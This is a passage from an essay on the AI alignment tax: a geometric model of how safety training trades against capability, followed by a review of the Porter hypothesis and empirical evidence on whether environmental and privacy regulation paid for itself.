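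Safety training moves the points by some amount, which Young calls δ. The length of this movement can't exceed a budget B, which stands for the penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version during training. The safety gain ΔS is the part of the movement that lies along the safety direction, and the capability change ΔC is the part that lies along the capability direction. If the angle between the two directions is α, the greatest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is

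ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions. It ranges from 0, when the safety direction is at right angles to every capability direction, to 1, when it is a combination of them. With a single capability, τ is cos² α, where α is the angle between the safety and capability directions.

Angles of 60° and 120° have cosines of 0.5 and −0.5, so τ is 0.25 in both cases. For a budget of B = 1, the table compares the greatest safety gain at the two angles for several changes in capability.

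| Capability change ΔC | Greatest safety gain at 60° | Greatest safety gain at 120° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

A developer who wants as much safety as possible gets the same safety gain at both angles, but capability rises by 0.5 at 60° and falls by 0.5 at 120°. A developer who cares only about capability would choose the bottom row, where the model also becomes safer at 60° but less safe at 120°.

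The tax rate τ is the same at both angles because squaring removes the minus sign. So τ measures how tightly safety and capability are coupled, but not whether the effect is a tax or a subsidy. The amount of safety available with no change in capability is still B√(1 − τ), or 0.87 at both angles. Someone who wants to know whether safety training will help or harm a capability should report cos α with its sign.

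Young allows for a negative tax, and proves that a capability improvement can add to the safety gain when it points partly in the safety direction. But Young also says that when the angle α is near zero, a gain in safety brings a nearly equal loss of capability, which is inconsistent with the paper's own equation. At α = 0, the equation becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, and the one-to-one loss occurs at 180°.

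### What Young's theory assumes

The theory depends on safety and capability having fairly stable directions. There is good evidence that a single direction controls much of a model's refusal behaviour, but refusal is only one part of safety. A system that distinguishes a student's chemistry homework from a plan to make a poison may need many directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), a case study of fine-tuned models, found that safety behaviour did not have a linear subspace of its own, which is a problem for any method that has to find a separate safety direction first.

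Young also assumes that training makes only small changes. After a large change, the directions may change too. The analysis covers average behaviour across many requests, but not a determined attacker looking for the one request that gets through. Young expects the tax to be higher in that case. The analysis also takes the safety direction as given. If researchers choose the wrong direction, they can move a model along it with very little loss of capability but without making the model safer.

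Young shows that the theory fits several earlier experiments, including some in which reasoning suffered more than other abilities. Young acknowledges that this isn't evidence for the theory, because many other models of the trade-off would fit just as well. The theory's prediction about model size would be a much better test.

According to that prediction, the tax rate has two parts. One comes from skills that really do overlap, such as persuasive and manipulative writing, which both require a good sense of what the reader believes. Making a model larger won't separate them. The other part comes from crowding, because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for unrelated concepts have to overlap a little. The expected overlap with m unrelated capabilities in a space of d dimensions is about m/d. With 100 such capabilities, crowding adds about 0.024 to the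 tax rate of a model with 4,096 dimensions, and half as much if the number of dimensions doubles. If the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, this part of the tax rate doesn't shrink.

Researchers could test this by plotting the tax on each task against the number of dimensions in models of the same family. A tax that keeps falling as dimensions increase would be due to crowding, and one that levels off would be due to real overlap. Young left this experiment to future work. It would be hard to do cleanly with existing models. For example, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that different sizes of Qwen2.5, a widely used open family, also differ in depth and pretraining settings.

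*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports that the tax disappears once model width (the number of dimensions) is taken into account. But the tax in that paper is a negative correlation between test scores across models, not a loss caused by safety training. The researchers also divided each model's scores by its width, which can create a positive correlation even when the abilities are unrelated.

### How the tax changes with capability and risk

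Even a perfect measurement of the tax on one model wouldn't give the tax on its successors. A safety tax function describes how the tax varies with the capability of the system and the amount of risk people accept. In symbols,

T(C, r) = safety effort that keeps risk below r at capability C ÷ effort that produces capability C

Engineers can solve some safety problems once and then apply the solution cheaply, as with fire-resistant materials, which work in a tall building as well as a small one. If a solution to an AI safety problem cost €50 million to find and almost nothing to apply, the tax would be 50% on a system that cost €100 million and 5% on one that cost €1 billion. Other problems are more like computer security, where defenders never finish because each new technology gives attackers new ways in. The tax for these problems might stay constant or rise. Many problems are a mixture,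 with high costs while researchers look for a solution and a smaller permanent cost afterwards.

Leike gave a reason to expect the tax to rise at some point. Current methods depend on people judging a model's answers, so they will stop working on tasks that people can't judge. Developers will then need new methods, which could have a larger tax. The tax might also grow as developers correct one failure after another. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* includes a simple model in which this happens, but its experiments didn't test whether real corrections use up capability in this way.

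A high tax may not be a serious problem if it applies to a small base. Leike considered using AI systems to do the alignment research for each new generation of models. If the computing for that research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the new model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%. A company could afford that, although a 1,000% tax on everything it sold would ruin it. The calculation holds only if the performance tax stays about the same from one generation to the next, since otherwise the taxes compound.

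The accepted risk r can affect the tax as much as capability does. For a well-understood danger such as a bridge collapsing, engineers can greatly reduce the risk by adding some steel. Nobody knows how hard it will be to align systems far more capable than today's, so cutting the risk of a disaster from 5% to 0.1% could cost a little more or many times more. Two developers with identical models can therefore face very different taxes if one accepts more risk than the other.

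## Three versions of the Porter hypothesis

The alignment tax would be negative if constraining a model also made it a better product. Porter made a similar claim about factories in 1991. The obvious objection was that if a cleaner process made more money, firms would adopt it without a law. Economists have since split the claim into three versions, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

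### What Porter and van der Linde argued

Porter first argued in a short magazine essay that strict environmental rules "often enhance" a firm's advantage over its rivals. Many economists objected, and Porter and van der Linde (1995) replied with a fuller version in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*. They set aside the rules' benefits to the public and discussed only the costs to firms. They agreed that if technology, products and customers' needs never changed, every firm would already have found its cheapest way to operate, and any new rule would raise its costs. But real firms have limited attention and don't know all their options, so a well-designed rule can lead them to innovations that save part of the cost of compliance, or even more than the full cost. Porter and van der Linde called these savings innovation offsets.

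They gave five reasons to expect useful innovation from a good rule.

1. It alerts firms to waste. One large chemicals producer thought it had 40 waste streams, and an audit found 497.
2. A duty to report pollution can have this effect without any limit on the pollution itself. US law made more than 20,000 plants report their releases of some 320 toxic chemicals, and collecting the information often led to reductions.
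3. It makes firms more certain that an investment in cleaner production will be worth the money.
4. It puts pressure on firms, much as a strong competitor or a demanding customer does, and this helps to overcome inertia.
5. It prevents a firm from gaining on its rivals by skipping the investment while the new methods are still expensive.

Porter and van der Linde also listed a sixth purpose of regulation, which is to improve the environment when innovation doesn't repay the full cost of compliance. So they accepted that some good rules are a net cost to firms.

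Porter and van der Linde preferred strict rules to lax ones. A firm can meet a lax rule by treating its waste after producing it, while a strict rule may force it to redesign the process. The redesign costs more, but they argued that the savings could grow even faster than the cost.

One of their cases is the Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery maker that faced closure for violating its discharge permits. A conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000. Robbins instead spent $220,000 on a closed system that purified and reused the water from its plating lines. The system saved over $115,000 a year in water, chemicals, disposal and laboratory fees, and the cleaner water reduced the number of defective pieces.

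Compared with having no rule at all, Robbins spent $220,000 and recovered it in about two years, ignoring interest, which supports the claim that the rule left the company better off. The new system also cost $280,000 less up front than the treatment plant, but that saving shows only that it was a cheaper way to comply.

### Weak, narrow and strong

Jaffe and Palmer (1997) distinguished three versions of the Porter hypothesis, and *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) explains how later researchers have used them. The weak version holds that well-designed regulation spurs certain kinds of innovation. The narrow version holds that flexible rules, which let firms choose how to comply, spur more innovation than prescriptive ones. The strong version holds that in many cases the innovation more than covers the cost of compliance.

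Someone can accept the weak version and reject the strong one. Suppose a rule costs a factory €10 million a year, and its engineers respond with an invention that saves €3 million. The rule has spurred innovation, but the factory is still €7 million worse off. If the engineers would otherwise have worked on something worth €4 million, the net cost rises to €11 million. Porter and van der Linde doubted that diverting engineers from other work was a big problem, because firms had explored environmental improvements so little that the returns should still be high.

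Whether a rule leaves a firm better off also depends on the type of innovation it prompts. Porter and van der Linde distinguished between innovations that only help a firm deal with pollution and those that also improve its product or process. A cheaper scrubber can bring the cost of compliance down towards zero but not below it. To come out ahead, the firm must usually gain something else, such as higher yields or a product that customers will pay more for.

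The strong version is hard to refute because it covers only well-designed rules and claims only that they often pay for themselves. A defender can dismiss any expensive rule as badly designed. But Porter and van der Linde did specify that a good rule leaves the method to industry, encourages continuous improvement instead of locking in one technology, and creates as little uncertainty as possible. A fair test would sort rules by these criteria before anyone looked at the results.

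### If it pays, why not do it anyway?

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, argued that innovation offsets are special cases and "minuscule relative to control costs". Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* cites official 1992 figures of $102 billion for US spending on pollution control and less than $2 billion for the offsets, or under 2% of the cost. These figures could leave out some gains that Porter and van der Linde had in mind, such as fewer defective products, but those gains would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

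The theoretical objection is simpler. A rule removes some of the methods a firm could use, and the best of a shorter list can't be better than the best of the full list:

highest profit using permitted methods ≤ highest profit using any method

A firm that could make more money by polluting less would already do so. Economists often say that nobody finds a $10 bill on the ground, because someone would have picked it up. In one of Porter and van der Linde's own cases, regulators required Dow Chemical to close some of its evaporation ponds, and the company spent $250,000 on a new process that saved $2.4 million a year. The investment paid for itself in under six weeks, so it's odd that Dow needed a regulator to prompt it.

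Porter and van der Linde replied that firms do miss chances to save money. In Green Lights, a voluntary programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, nearly 80% of lighting upgrades paid for themselves within two years, yet firms made them only after joining. This is good evidence that firms overlook savings. But the agency only offered advice and encouragement, so it's also evidence that firms may not need a mandate. Porter and van der Linde also cited a study of 29 chemical plants in which only one of 181 waste-reduction activities raised net costs. But the plants had chosen these activities, and would have rejected many unprofitable ones beforehand.

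The inequality is true, but it doesn't prove that a rule can't raise profits. That conclusion also requires that decision-makers know their options and want the highest profit, and that rivals and customers would behave the same way with or without the rule. Ambec and colleagues review economic models in which one of these assumptions fails.

In one group of models, the manager's interests differ from the firm's. Suppose a project costs 100 now and returns 150 next year, and the manager gives anything in the future half weight. Starting today looks like a loss of 25, because the manager values the 150 at only 75, while starting next year looks like a gain of 25, half of the 50 profit. The manager therefore plans to start next year, and makes the same calculation when next year comes. A legal deadline ends the delay, and the firm gains 50. Other managers avoid risk, perhaps because a failed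 project would hurt their careers more than a success would help. If a rule bans the old process, doing nothing is no longer the safe choice for them.

Private information inside a firm can have a similar effect. The head of a division may know that a cleaner and more productive process would cost €6 million, but tell headquarters it would cost €8 million and keep the difference as slack in the budget. In a 2002 model by Ambec and Barla, environmental regulation reduces what managers can gain from exaggerating. The owners benefit if this saves them more than compliance costs. Part of their gain is the manager's loss, however, so the firm's profit overstates the combined benefit to owners and managers.

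In other models, every firm maximises profit, but its research also helps its competitors. Suppose a research project costs 10 and is worth 8 to the firm that does it and 8 to its only rival. A firm that does the research alone loses 2, so neither firm does any. If a rule forces both to do it, each pays 10, gets 16 and ends up 6 ahead. The argument about a shorter list of options doesn't apply here, because the rule also changes what the rival does. But a research subsidy could solve the same problem without regulating pollution.

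Firms can also fail to coordinate on product quality. In a 2009 model by André and others, companies sell differentiated products and could all earn more by selling greener ones, but none gains by switching alone. A minimum standard makes them all switch at once. The problem is worse when customers can't tell which products are green, because an honest producer then can't charge extra for them.

These models show that regulation can be profitable for firms in principle, but not how often it is, or whether a regulator would know which firms have this kind of problem. A rule that corrects one company's procrastination also applies to its well-run competitors, which may have no easy savings left. Regulation can also raise profits without any innovation. If a government gives free pollution permits to existing firms, newcomers face higher costs and the existing firms can charge more.

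A model by David Popp could reconcile the case studies with the national figures. Returns to research are very uneven, so a few innovations save a lot of money while the average one doesn't repay the cost of the rule. Researchers who collect success stories will therefore find real ones even if regulation is expensive overall.

### Do rules spur innovation?

Jaffe and Palmer compared what industries spent on pollution control with what they spent on research. When control costs were 1% higher, research spending was 0.15% higher. They found no significant effect on the total number of patents.

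The higher research spending suggests that firms didn't just move money from other research to environmental work. But research spending is an input, and some of it may have gone into meeting the rule at the lowest cost. Control costs are also an imperfect measure of how strict a rule is, because an old plant can spend more than a new one to meet the same standard.

Studies of environmental patents give clearer results. Ambec and colleagues list eight that found a positive relationship between regulation and patenting. In one, Popp found that strict limits on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides in the United States, Germany and Japan were each followed by a large increase in domestic patents for reducing those gases. Another found that US car emission standards led American firms to patent more relative to foreign competitors.

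Rules can raise the number of environmental patents without raising the total number of patents if inventors move from other subjects. A real increase in the total might also be too small to detect, because environmental patents are a small part of it. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters a lot for the strong version of the hypothesis.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation had a positive effect on green innovation overall. This strongly supports the weak version if "innovation" means green innovation, but we would expect rules about pollution to produce more inventions for reducing it.

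### The sulphur dioxide market

The best-known test of flexible regulation began in 1990, when the United States created a market in allowances to emit sulphur dioxide. Since 1978, the rules had in effect forced new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, even where low-sulphur coal would have been cheaper (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000, *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*). The 1990 law instead capped total emissions from power stations at about half their 1980 level. The government issued allowances to each plant, mostly for free, and a plant had to hold one for every ton it emitted. Plants could sell or save their spare allowances.

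Trading reduces costs because some plants can cut emissions more cheaply than others. If one plant can remove a ton for $100 and another for $400, the second can pay the first $250 to remove a ton in its place. Both are $150 better off, and total emissions are the same. A plant that finds a cheaper method has a reason to cut emissions below its own limit, because it can sell the allowances it no longer needs.

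The savings were large, but a widely read account misstates them. In the 2011 working paper that became their review, Ambec and colleagues wrote that compliance costs were "40% to 140% lower than projection". Costs can't be more than 100% below projection unless the plants made money by complying, yet they add in the same sentence that the programme still had a net cost. The mistake comes from their source, Burtraw's *Innovation Under the Tradable Sulfur Dioxide Emission Permits Program* (2000), which gives the same range in its abstract.

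The likely explanation is that the percentages use the wrong base. *Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits* (Burtraw, 1998) lists five earlier projections of the long-run annual cost and a newer estimate of about $1.0 billion. The lowest figures in the five projections range from $1.4 billion to $2.4 billion, which is 40% to 140% above the newer estimate. Measured against those figures, the newer estimate is 29% to 58% lower.

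| Year of projection | Lowest projected annual cost | Projection's excess over $1.0 billion | Reduction from the projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | $1.9 billion | 90% | 47% |
| 1993 | $2.4 billion | 140% | 58% |
| 1994 | $2.2 billion | 120% | 55% |
| 1995 | $2.3 billion | 130% | 57% |
| 1995 | $1.4 billion | 40% | 29% |

This reconstruction also fits Burtraw's 1998 statement that costs would be almost one-half lower than legislators' information had indicated. The $1.0 billion is a model's estimate for 2010, not a record of what plants spent. Early savings were smaller. Researchers at MIT estimated the 1995 cost at about $720 million, only slightly below forecasts that started at $800 million.

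Most of the reduction came from causes other than trading. Carlson and colleagues found that cheaper fuel had lowered the cost of removing an extra ton by about $200, and technical improvements by almost $50. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute a substantial part of the programme's cost-effectiveness to railway deregulation. Porter and van der Linde had presented the low price of allowances as a vivid example of innovation bringing costs below forecasts. But as Carlson and colleagues point out, a low price shows that the forecasts were too high but not why.

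Flexibility did help plants take advantage of the cheaper coal. Carlson and colleagues estimated that, in the long run, forcing plants to install scrubbers would cost almost $1.6 billion a year more than ideal trading. A uniform limit on emission rates that let each plant choose its method would cost $784 million a year more than ideal trading. So roughly half of the potential saving comes from letting plants choose their method, and the rest from trading. In 1995 and 1996, plants missed most of the gains from trading, and their costs were about $300 million a year above the minimum.

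The narrow version predicts more innovation, which lower costs alone don't demonstrate. Switching to cheaper coal is mostly a substitution. Burtraw credits innovation with a large part of the savings, but this innovation was mainly changes in organisation and production, not patented inventions. Besides fuel blending, Ambec and colleagues mention a shift of responsibility from engineers to financial executives, who treated allowances as assets. Coal mines, railways and scrubber makers also had to compete with one another for the first time. Burtraw adds that an important part of the cost reduction was already under way before the programme.

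Trading may even weaken some incentives to innovate. Taylor et al. (2005) cite the legal scholar David Driesen, who argues that a plant with high costs can buy allowances instead of looking for a better method, which offsets the extra effort of the plants that sell them. Driesen expects a pollution tax to work better, because a firm saves money on every additional ton it removes. Sweden's 1992 charge on nitrogen oxides is consistent with this. A study of 114 combustion plants found that they cut emissions extensively at little or no cost, largely through learning and better technology.

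### Recent tests of the narrow version

Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, compared the two kinds of rules in 14 countries between 1990 and 2015. A one-point rise in the OECD's index of how strict market-based policies (taxes and tradable permits) are was associated with roughly 38% more private spending on environmental research. Stricter emission limits and standards had no significant effect. The sample has only 176 observations and leaves out the United States, Germany and Japan, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

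Herzer found only five earlier tests, and their results conflict. One found that performance standards made firms more likely to have a budget for environmental research, while taxes and technology standards had no effect. Another found that market-based policies increased green patents. The other three found that stricter non-market policies were associated with more green patents, and that market-based policies had no effect or a negative one.

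Herzer blames part of the conflict on an older version of the OECD index. It counted government funding for clean-energy research as a non-market policy, so patents resulting from that funding would look like evidence that emission standards work. It also counted guaranteed prices for renewable electricity as a market-based policy. Herzer's version puts both in a separate category.

Zhang and colleagues say the 58 papers they examined support the narrow version. But they found that command-and-control regulation (mandatory standards and limits) drove green innovation most consistently and effectively, which looks more like evidence against that version.

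The evidence is hard to interpret partly because "flexible" and "market-based" don't mean the same thing. An emissions limit that lets each plant choose its method meets Porter and van der Linde's demand that rules target outcomes, although they thought taxes and permits gave a better incentive to keep improving. Herzer's index puts such a limit in the same category as an order to install a particular machine. A study that finds no effect for this category could therefore be averaging useful rules with useless ones, while a positive effect could come from the flexible rules within it. The narrow version remains plausible. The sulphur dioxide programme is good evidence that freedom to choose a method lowers costs, but the evidence that this freedom produces more innovation is mixed.

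## Whether regulation has paid for itself

A flexible rule can cost firms much less than a rigid one and still leave them worse off than no rule would. The strong version of the Porter hypothesis holds that the innovation prompted by regulation often more than repays the cost of compliance. Economists test this by comparing firms under strict rules with similar firms under looser ones.

Most of these studies measure total factor productivity, which is how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour, machinery, energy and materials. If a factory hires people to run a scrubber, its productivity falls because it makes the same goods with more staff. Productivity rises if the rule also leads the factory to adopt a better process. The measure includes both the cost of compliance and any innovation offset, but not the value of cleaner air to the neighbours. It also differs from profit, because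 a factory that becomes less productive may be able to raise its prices.

Older studies mostly found losses. Ambec and colleagues cite an estimate that limits on sulphur dioxide slowed US productivity growth by 43% in the 1970s. Later results vary much more.

### A survey of factories in seven countries

Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2009), in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, tested whether environmental rules lead to innovation and whether that innovation leads to profit. They used a 2003 postal survey of about 4,200 manufacturing sites in the United States, Canada, Japan, Germany, France, Hungary and Norway. Managers rated how strict their environmental rules were and reported whether the site had a budget for environmental research and whether it had made a profit over the past three years.

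Sites under very strict rules were more likely to have a research budget than sites under moderately strict ones, and this research was associated with a better chance of making a profit. The very strict rules directly lowered the probability of a profit by 7.8 percentage points. Their effect on research raised it by about 1.8 points, which offset a little under a quarter of that drop and left a net loss of 6 points.

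The positive part of this result is shaky. Profitable sites can more easily afford research, so the researchers predicted each site's research from how common research budgets were in the same industry and country. That doesn't fully solve the problem, because a booming industry may have both more research and higher profits. The benefit of innovation is also no longer statistically significant when they measure total research spending or use sales instead of profit. The paper's main results give identical figures for the effect of innovation and the effect of lax rules, which looks like a copying error. The printed figure is far too small to produce the 1.8 points.

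The estimate of the direct loss may also be biased, because the same manager rated the rules and reported the profits. A manager with poor results may be quicker to call the rules strict.

### Losses that turn into gains

The survey covered only one point in time, and Porter and van der Linde had said that innovation takes time to pay off. To allow for this delay, Lanoie, Patry and Lajeunesse (2001), in *Environmental Regulation and Productivity*, studied 17 manufacturing industries in Quebec from 1985 to 1994. They measured the strictness of regulation by the share of an industry's costs that went into pollution-control equipment, and compared changes in this share with productivity growth in the same year and the next three.

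They estimate that when the share rises by 0.1 percentage points, productivity falls by about 0.26% in the first year and barely recovers in the second. It then grows in the third and fourth years, ending about 0.43% above its starting level. This is the clearest evidence that a study with a short time frame can make an investment look like a loss.

Lanoie, Patry and Lajeunesse found that less polluting industries gained from regulation in the long run, while more polluting ones lost. They had expected the opposite, as Porter's argument implies, because the dirtiest industries have the most waste to eliminate and so should gain most. The gains were clearest in industries that faced more foreign competition.

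These results rest on 102 observations. The researchers also report the same long-run gain using moving averages, but that version is the same equation rearranged, so it adds no support. Their measure of strictness could also mislead, because an industry that buys pollution-control equipment may be replacing its other machinery at the same time, and the new machinery could explain the later gains.

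An earlier Quebec study examined workplace safety rules, which are closer to AI safety than rules on soot are. *Regulation and Productivity in the Quebec Manufacturing Sector* reports that mandatory accident-prevention programmes and fines for safety violations raised productivity growth between 1985 and 1988, while workers' right to protective reassignment lowered it. Lanoie, Patry and Lajeunesse later found no significant effect of safety regulation, but they combined inspections, fines, prevention programmes and reassignments into a single measure, which could hide opposing effects.

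### Los Angeles refineries and American factories

The best-known case of strict rules that seem to have paid for themselves comes from the oil refineries around Los Angeles, which has some of the worst air in the United States. *Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (Berman and Bui, 1998) compared these refineries with others in the country between 1979 and 1992, while the local regulator was adding and tightening rules. On average, each rule cost a plant $3 million when it had to comply and another $5 million when the rule became stricter. Yet from 1987 to 1992, productivity rose sharply at the Los Angeles refineries and fell at the others.

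Berman and Bui concluded that the gross cost of regulation may be far greater than the net cost. Later reviews overstate their result. Ambec and colleagues write that the Los Angeles refineries had significantly higher productivity than other American ones, but Berman and Bui's working paper describes a recovery to the national average. Most of the earlier decline in productivity came before the local rules, so some of the recovery might have happened without them.

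If the new equipment was productive, refineries elsewhere should have wanted it too. Berman and Bui suggest that those refineries were waiting because the return was uncertain, and a firm can benefit from holding off until it knows more. On this account, the rule forced the Los Angeles refineries to make an uncertain investment that turned out well. That doesn't show that forcing firms to make such investments is profitable on average.

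Other evidence on refineries is less favourable. *Environmental Regulation, Abatement, and Productivity* reports that American refineries and paper mills lost productivity to pollution control between 1974 and 2000, though the losses slowly shrank.

*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, a much larger study by Greenstone, List and Syverson, found productivity losses across American manufacturing. It used nearly 1.2 million plant observations from 1972 to 1993. Because counties that fail a federal air-quality standard face stricter rules, the economists could compare polluting plants under different levels of regulation. Among the plants that survived, stricter rules were associated with about 2.6% lower productivity.

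Two problems made this loss look smaller than it was. If regulated plants raise their prices, the value of their output rises even if they produce no more. And if the least productive plants close, average productivity rises even if no plant improves. After correcting for both, Greenstone and colleagues estimated a loss of 4.8%, or about $14.7 billion of output a year in 1987 dollars. Carbon monoxide rules, however, appeared to raise productivity, mainly at refineries, which fits what Berman and Bui found. So the Los Angeles result may well be real, but it seems unusual.

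### Three million European firms

*Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area*, a European Central Bank working paper by Benatti, Groiss and colleagues, followed nearly three million firms in six countries from 2003 to 2019. It used the OECD's index of environmental policy to measure how strict environmental policy was, and compared high polluters with low polluters because tighter rules should affect high polluters more.

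A large tightening of environmental policy reduced high polluters' productivity growth by about four percentage points over five years, roughly a third of their normal growth. Low polluters lost nothing or gained slightly. Emission limits did more harm than taxes and tradable permits. Support for green technology eventually raised productivity, but much of that support is subsidy, so the gain is weak evidence that a constraint can pay for itself.

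High polluters with more patents, or with more equity relative to debt, lost less, and very large ones had gained by the third year. But an extra 3,300 employees offset only about a tenth of the loss. A firm's starting productivity mattered much more than its size.

Few firms publish their emissions, so the researchers trained a machine-learning model on those that do and used it to predict other firms' emissions from their accounts. The number of employees and annual sales were among the best predictors. The "high polluter" label therefore partly reflects firm size, which makes it harder to separate the effects of pollution from those of size. Five years may also be too short to capture the benefits of regulation. In a related paper, Benatti and colleagues found that tighter rules led to more green patents, whose benefits could arrive later.

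### How an industry can gain while its firms lose

A country's industry can become more productive even if regulation makes most of its firms less so. Albrizio, Koźluk and Zipperer, a team at the OECD, used the same index of how strict environmental rules are to study both industries and firms. The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* reports that tighter rules were followed by faster productivity growth in the most technologically advanced industries across 17 countries, and that no industry had a significant loss. Among individual firms in 11 countries, however, only the most productive fifth gained, and the least productive half lost.

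Factory closures can explain the difference. Suppose an industry has four factories of 100 workers each, and a rule makes every factory 5% less productive. The weakest factory closes, and its workers take jobs at the best one.

| Factory | Output per worker before the rule | Output per worker after the rule | Workers after the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | Closed | 0 |
| B | 80 | 76 | 100 |
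| C | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| D | 120 | 114 | 200 |
| Whole industry | 90 | 99.75 | 400 |

The industry's productivity rises by almost 11%, even though every surviving factory became less productive and nobody invented anything. If the workers from factory A don't find new jobs, output per worker still rises, to 95, but total output falls from 36,000 to 28,500. An industry's productivity can therefore rise while it produces much less.

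The OECD team didn't observe closures directly, but their data on firms' ages suggested that weaker firms were less likely to survive. This matters for the strong version, because Porter and van der Linde said that firms would offset the cost through innovation. Closing weak firms benefits the economy if their workers and machines are put to better use elsewhere, but the owners of those firms would be unlikely to agree that the rule had paid for itself.

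In China, regulation seems to have led to both closures and real improvement. In 1998 the government required firms in about half of the country's prefectures to reduce sulphur dioxide. *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity* (Lu and Pless, 2025) compared these firms with unregulated firms elsewhere, using data from 1996 to 2006. In less polluting industries, regulated firms became 5% more productive on average than unregulated ones. In more polluting industries, there was no difference.

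Part of the 5% came from weaker firms closing and from labour, capital and sales moving to stronger ones. But surviving firms also bought newer machinery and used fewer materials, which is much closer to what Porter described. Private firms responded more than state-owned ones, which the government may have protected. The prefectures were chosen for their bad air, so they already differed from the rest. Lu and Pless adjust for existing trends, but China was changing so fast in these years that some other difference could have affected the results.

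The gains in Quebec and China came in cleaner industries, and in the euro area low polluters also did better than high polluters. Firms in cleaner industries usually need to spend less on compliance, so regulation seems most likely to pay for itself where compliance costs are low.

### Over 2,000 estimates

*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) is a meta-analysis of more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The estimates varied widely in direction and significance, and were most likely to be statistically insignificant. Positive effects were more likely in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of plants, firms or industries.

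Regulation can have a real effect even when a study's result is statistically insignificant. If a study estimates a 1% loss with a margin of error of three points, the true effect could be anything from a 4% loss to a 2% gain. Many insignificant results are therefore compatible with a small average cost, a small average benefit, or large effects that differ from place to place. But they are evidence against regulation usually having a large effect in either direction.

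Cohen and Tubb consider their findings consistent with the strong version, since strict but flexible rules could raise a country's competitiveness over time. We would also expect this pattern if regulation closed weak firms and moved their workers to better ones. A country-level study includes the resulting improvement, while a study of firms may find mostly losses. The 2,000 estimates also average about 20 per publication, and estimates from the same data aren't independent evidence.

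More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, a 2026 study of 48 countries by Mansouri and Tounsi, found that environmental taxes raised productivity in developed economies but had limited effects in developing ones. The study relied partly on countries' past carbon emissions to separate cause from effect. This works only if past emissions affect productivity through taxes alone, which is doubtful because emissions also reflect what a country produces. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis*, a review of 1,035 publications up to 2025, concludes that support for the strong version of the hypothesis still depends on context.

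### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer comparison for software companies than factory regulation. It has applied since May 2018, limits how organisations collect and use personal data, and gives people rights such as seeing or deleting what a company holds about them.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The exits may be less serious than they sound, because many apps have hardly any users. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will become popular. Using a model of the market, the paper estimated that the law would reduce both app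 use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

That estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, so it doesn't measure the law's net effect on society. But it is strong evidence against the idea that the law paid for itself through more innovation. If complying had led developers to better products on a large scale, we would expect the number of successful new apps to rise, or at least not to collapse. Other changes in the app market around 2018 could explain some of the fall, but the fall was very large.

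*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) studies established firms using records from a large cloud-computing provider. Compared with similar American firms, European firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and the computing they used by 15%. The researchers calculated that firms would make the same cuts if data became about 20% more expensive.

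If data makes up 5% of a firm's spending, a 20% rise in the cost of data adds about 1% to its total costs before the firm adjusts. The increase could be far larger for a company whose main product is built from data. A company that deletes data it never needed may lose very little, so the fall in storage alone doesn't show how much the law harmed firms.

Both studies suggest that the GDPR was a net cost to the firms it affected most. They cover only a few years, and a reputation for privacy could take longer to attract customers. But supporters of the law would need evidence that this happened, and neither study provides it.

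### What weakens the evidence

Economists rarely observe how strict a rule is, so many measure spending on pollution control instead. That spending also depends on a plant's age, and firms struggle to separate it from their other costs. Berman and Bui point out that some plants cut pollution voluntarily because it's easy for them. Including these plants in a comparison of spending and productivity makes compulsory rules look cheaper than they are.

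The OECD's index avoids some of these problems by scoring the policies themselves. But it covers mainly energy and transport, and it doesn't measure enforcement, so a strict law that nobody enforces would score highly even though it would cost firms almost nothing.

A study that compares rules and productivity in the same year counts the spending but misses later savings. Measuring productivity ten years later captures those savings, but also the effects of every recession, tax change and new technology in between. Firms that closed also drop out of the data, so the largest losses aren't counted. Ambec and colleagues mention a review that lists 50 or more problems of method and measurement in this literature.

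Publication bias is another concern. Journals prefer clear or surprising results, so a researcher who finds no effect may never publish. Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2023), in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001*, found substantial publication bias in research on why firms adopt an environmental management certificate. The bias could be smaller in studies of the Porter hypothesis, a related subject. It could also favour either side, since losses confirm standard theory and gains are more surprising. Cohen and Tubb collected many statistically insignificant estimates, which is mildly reassuring because it shows that such results do get published.

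### What to expect of a new safety rule

The claim that a new safety rule will pay for itself warrants initial doubt. For firms that must change a lot to comply, the evidence points to a net cost, though one smaller than the gross cost. If a rule requires little change, the most likely effect is close to zero, with a fair chance of a small gain.

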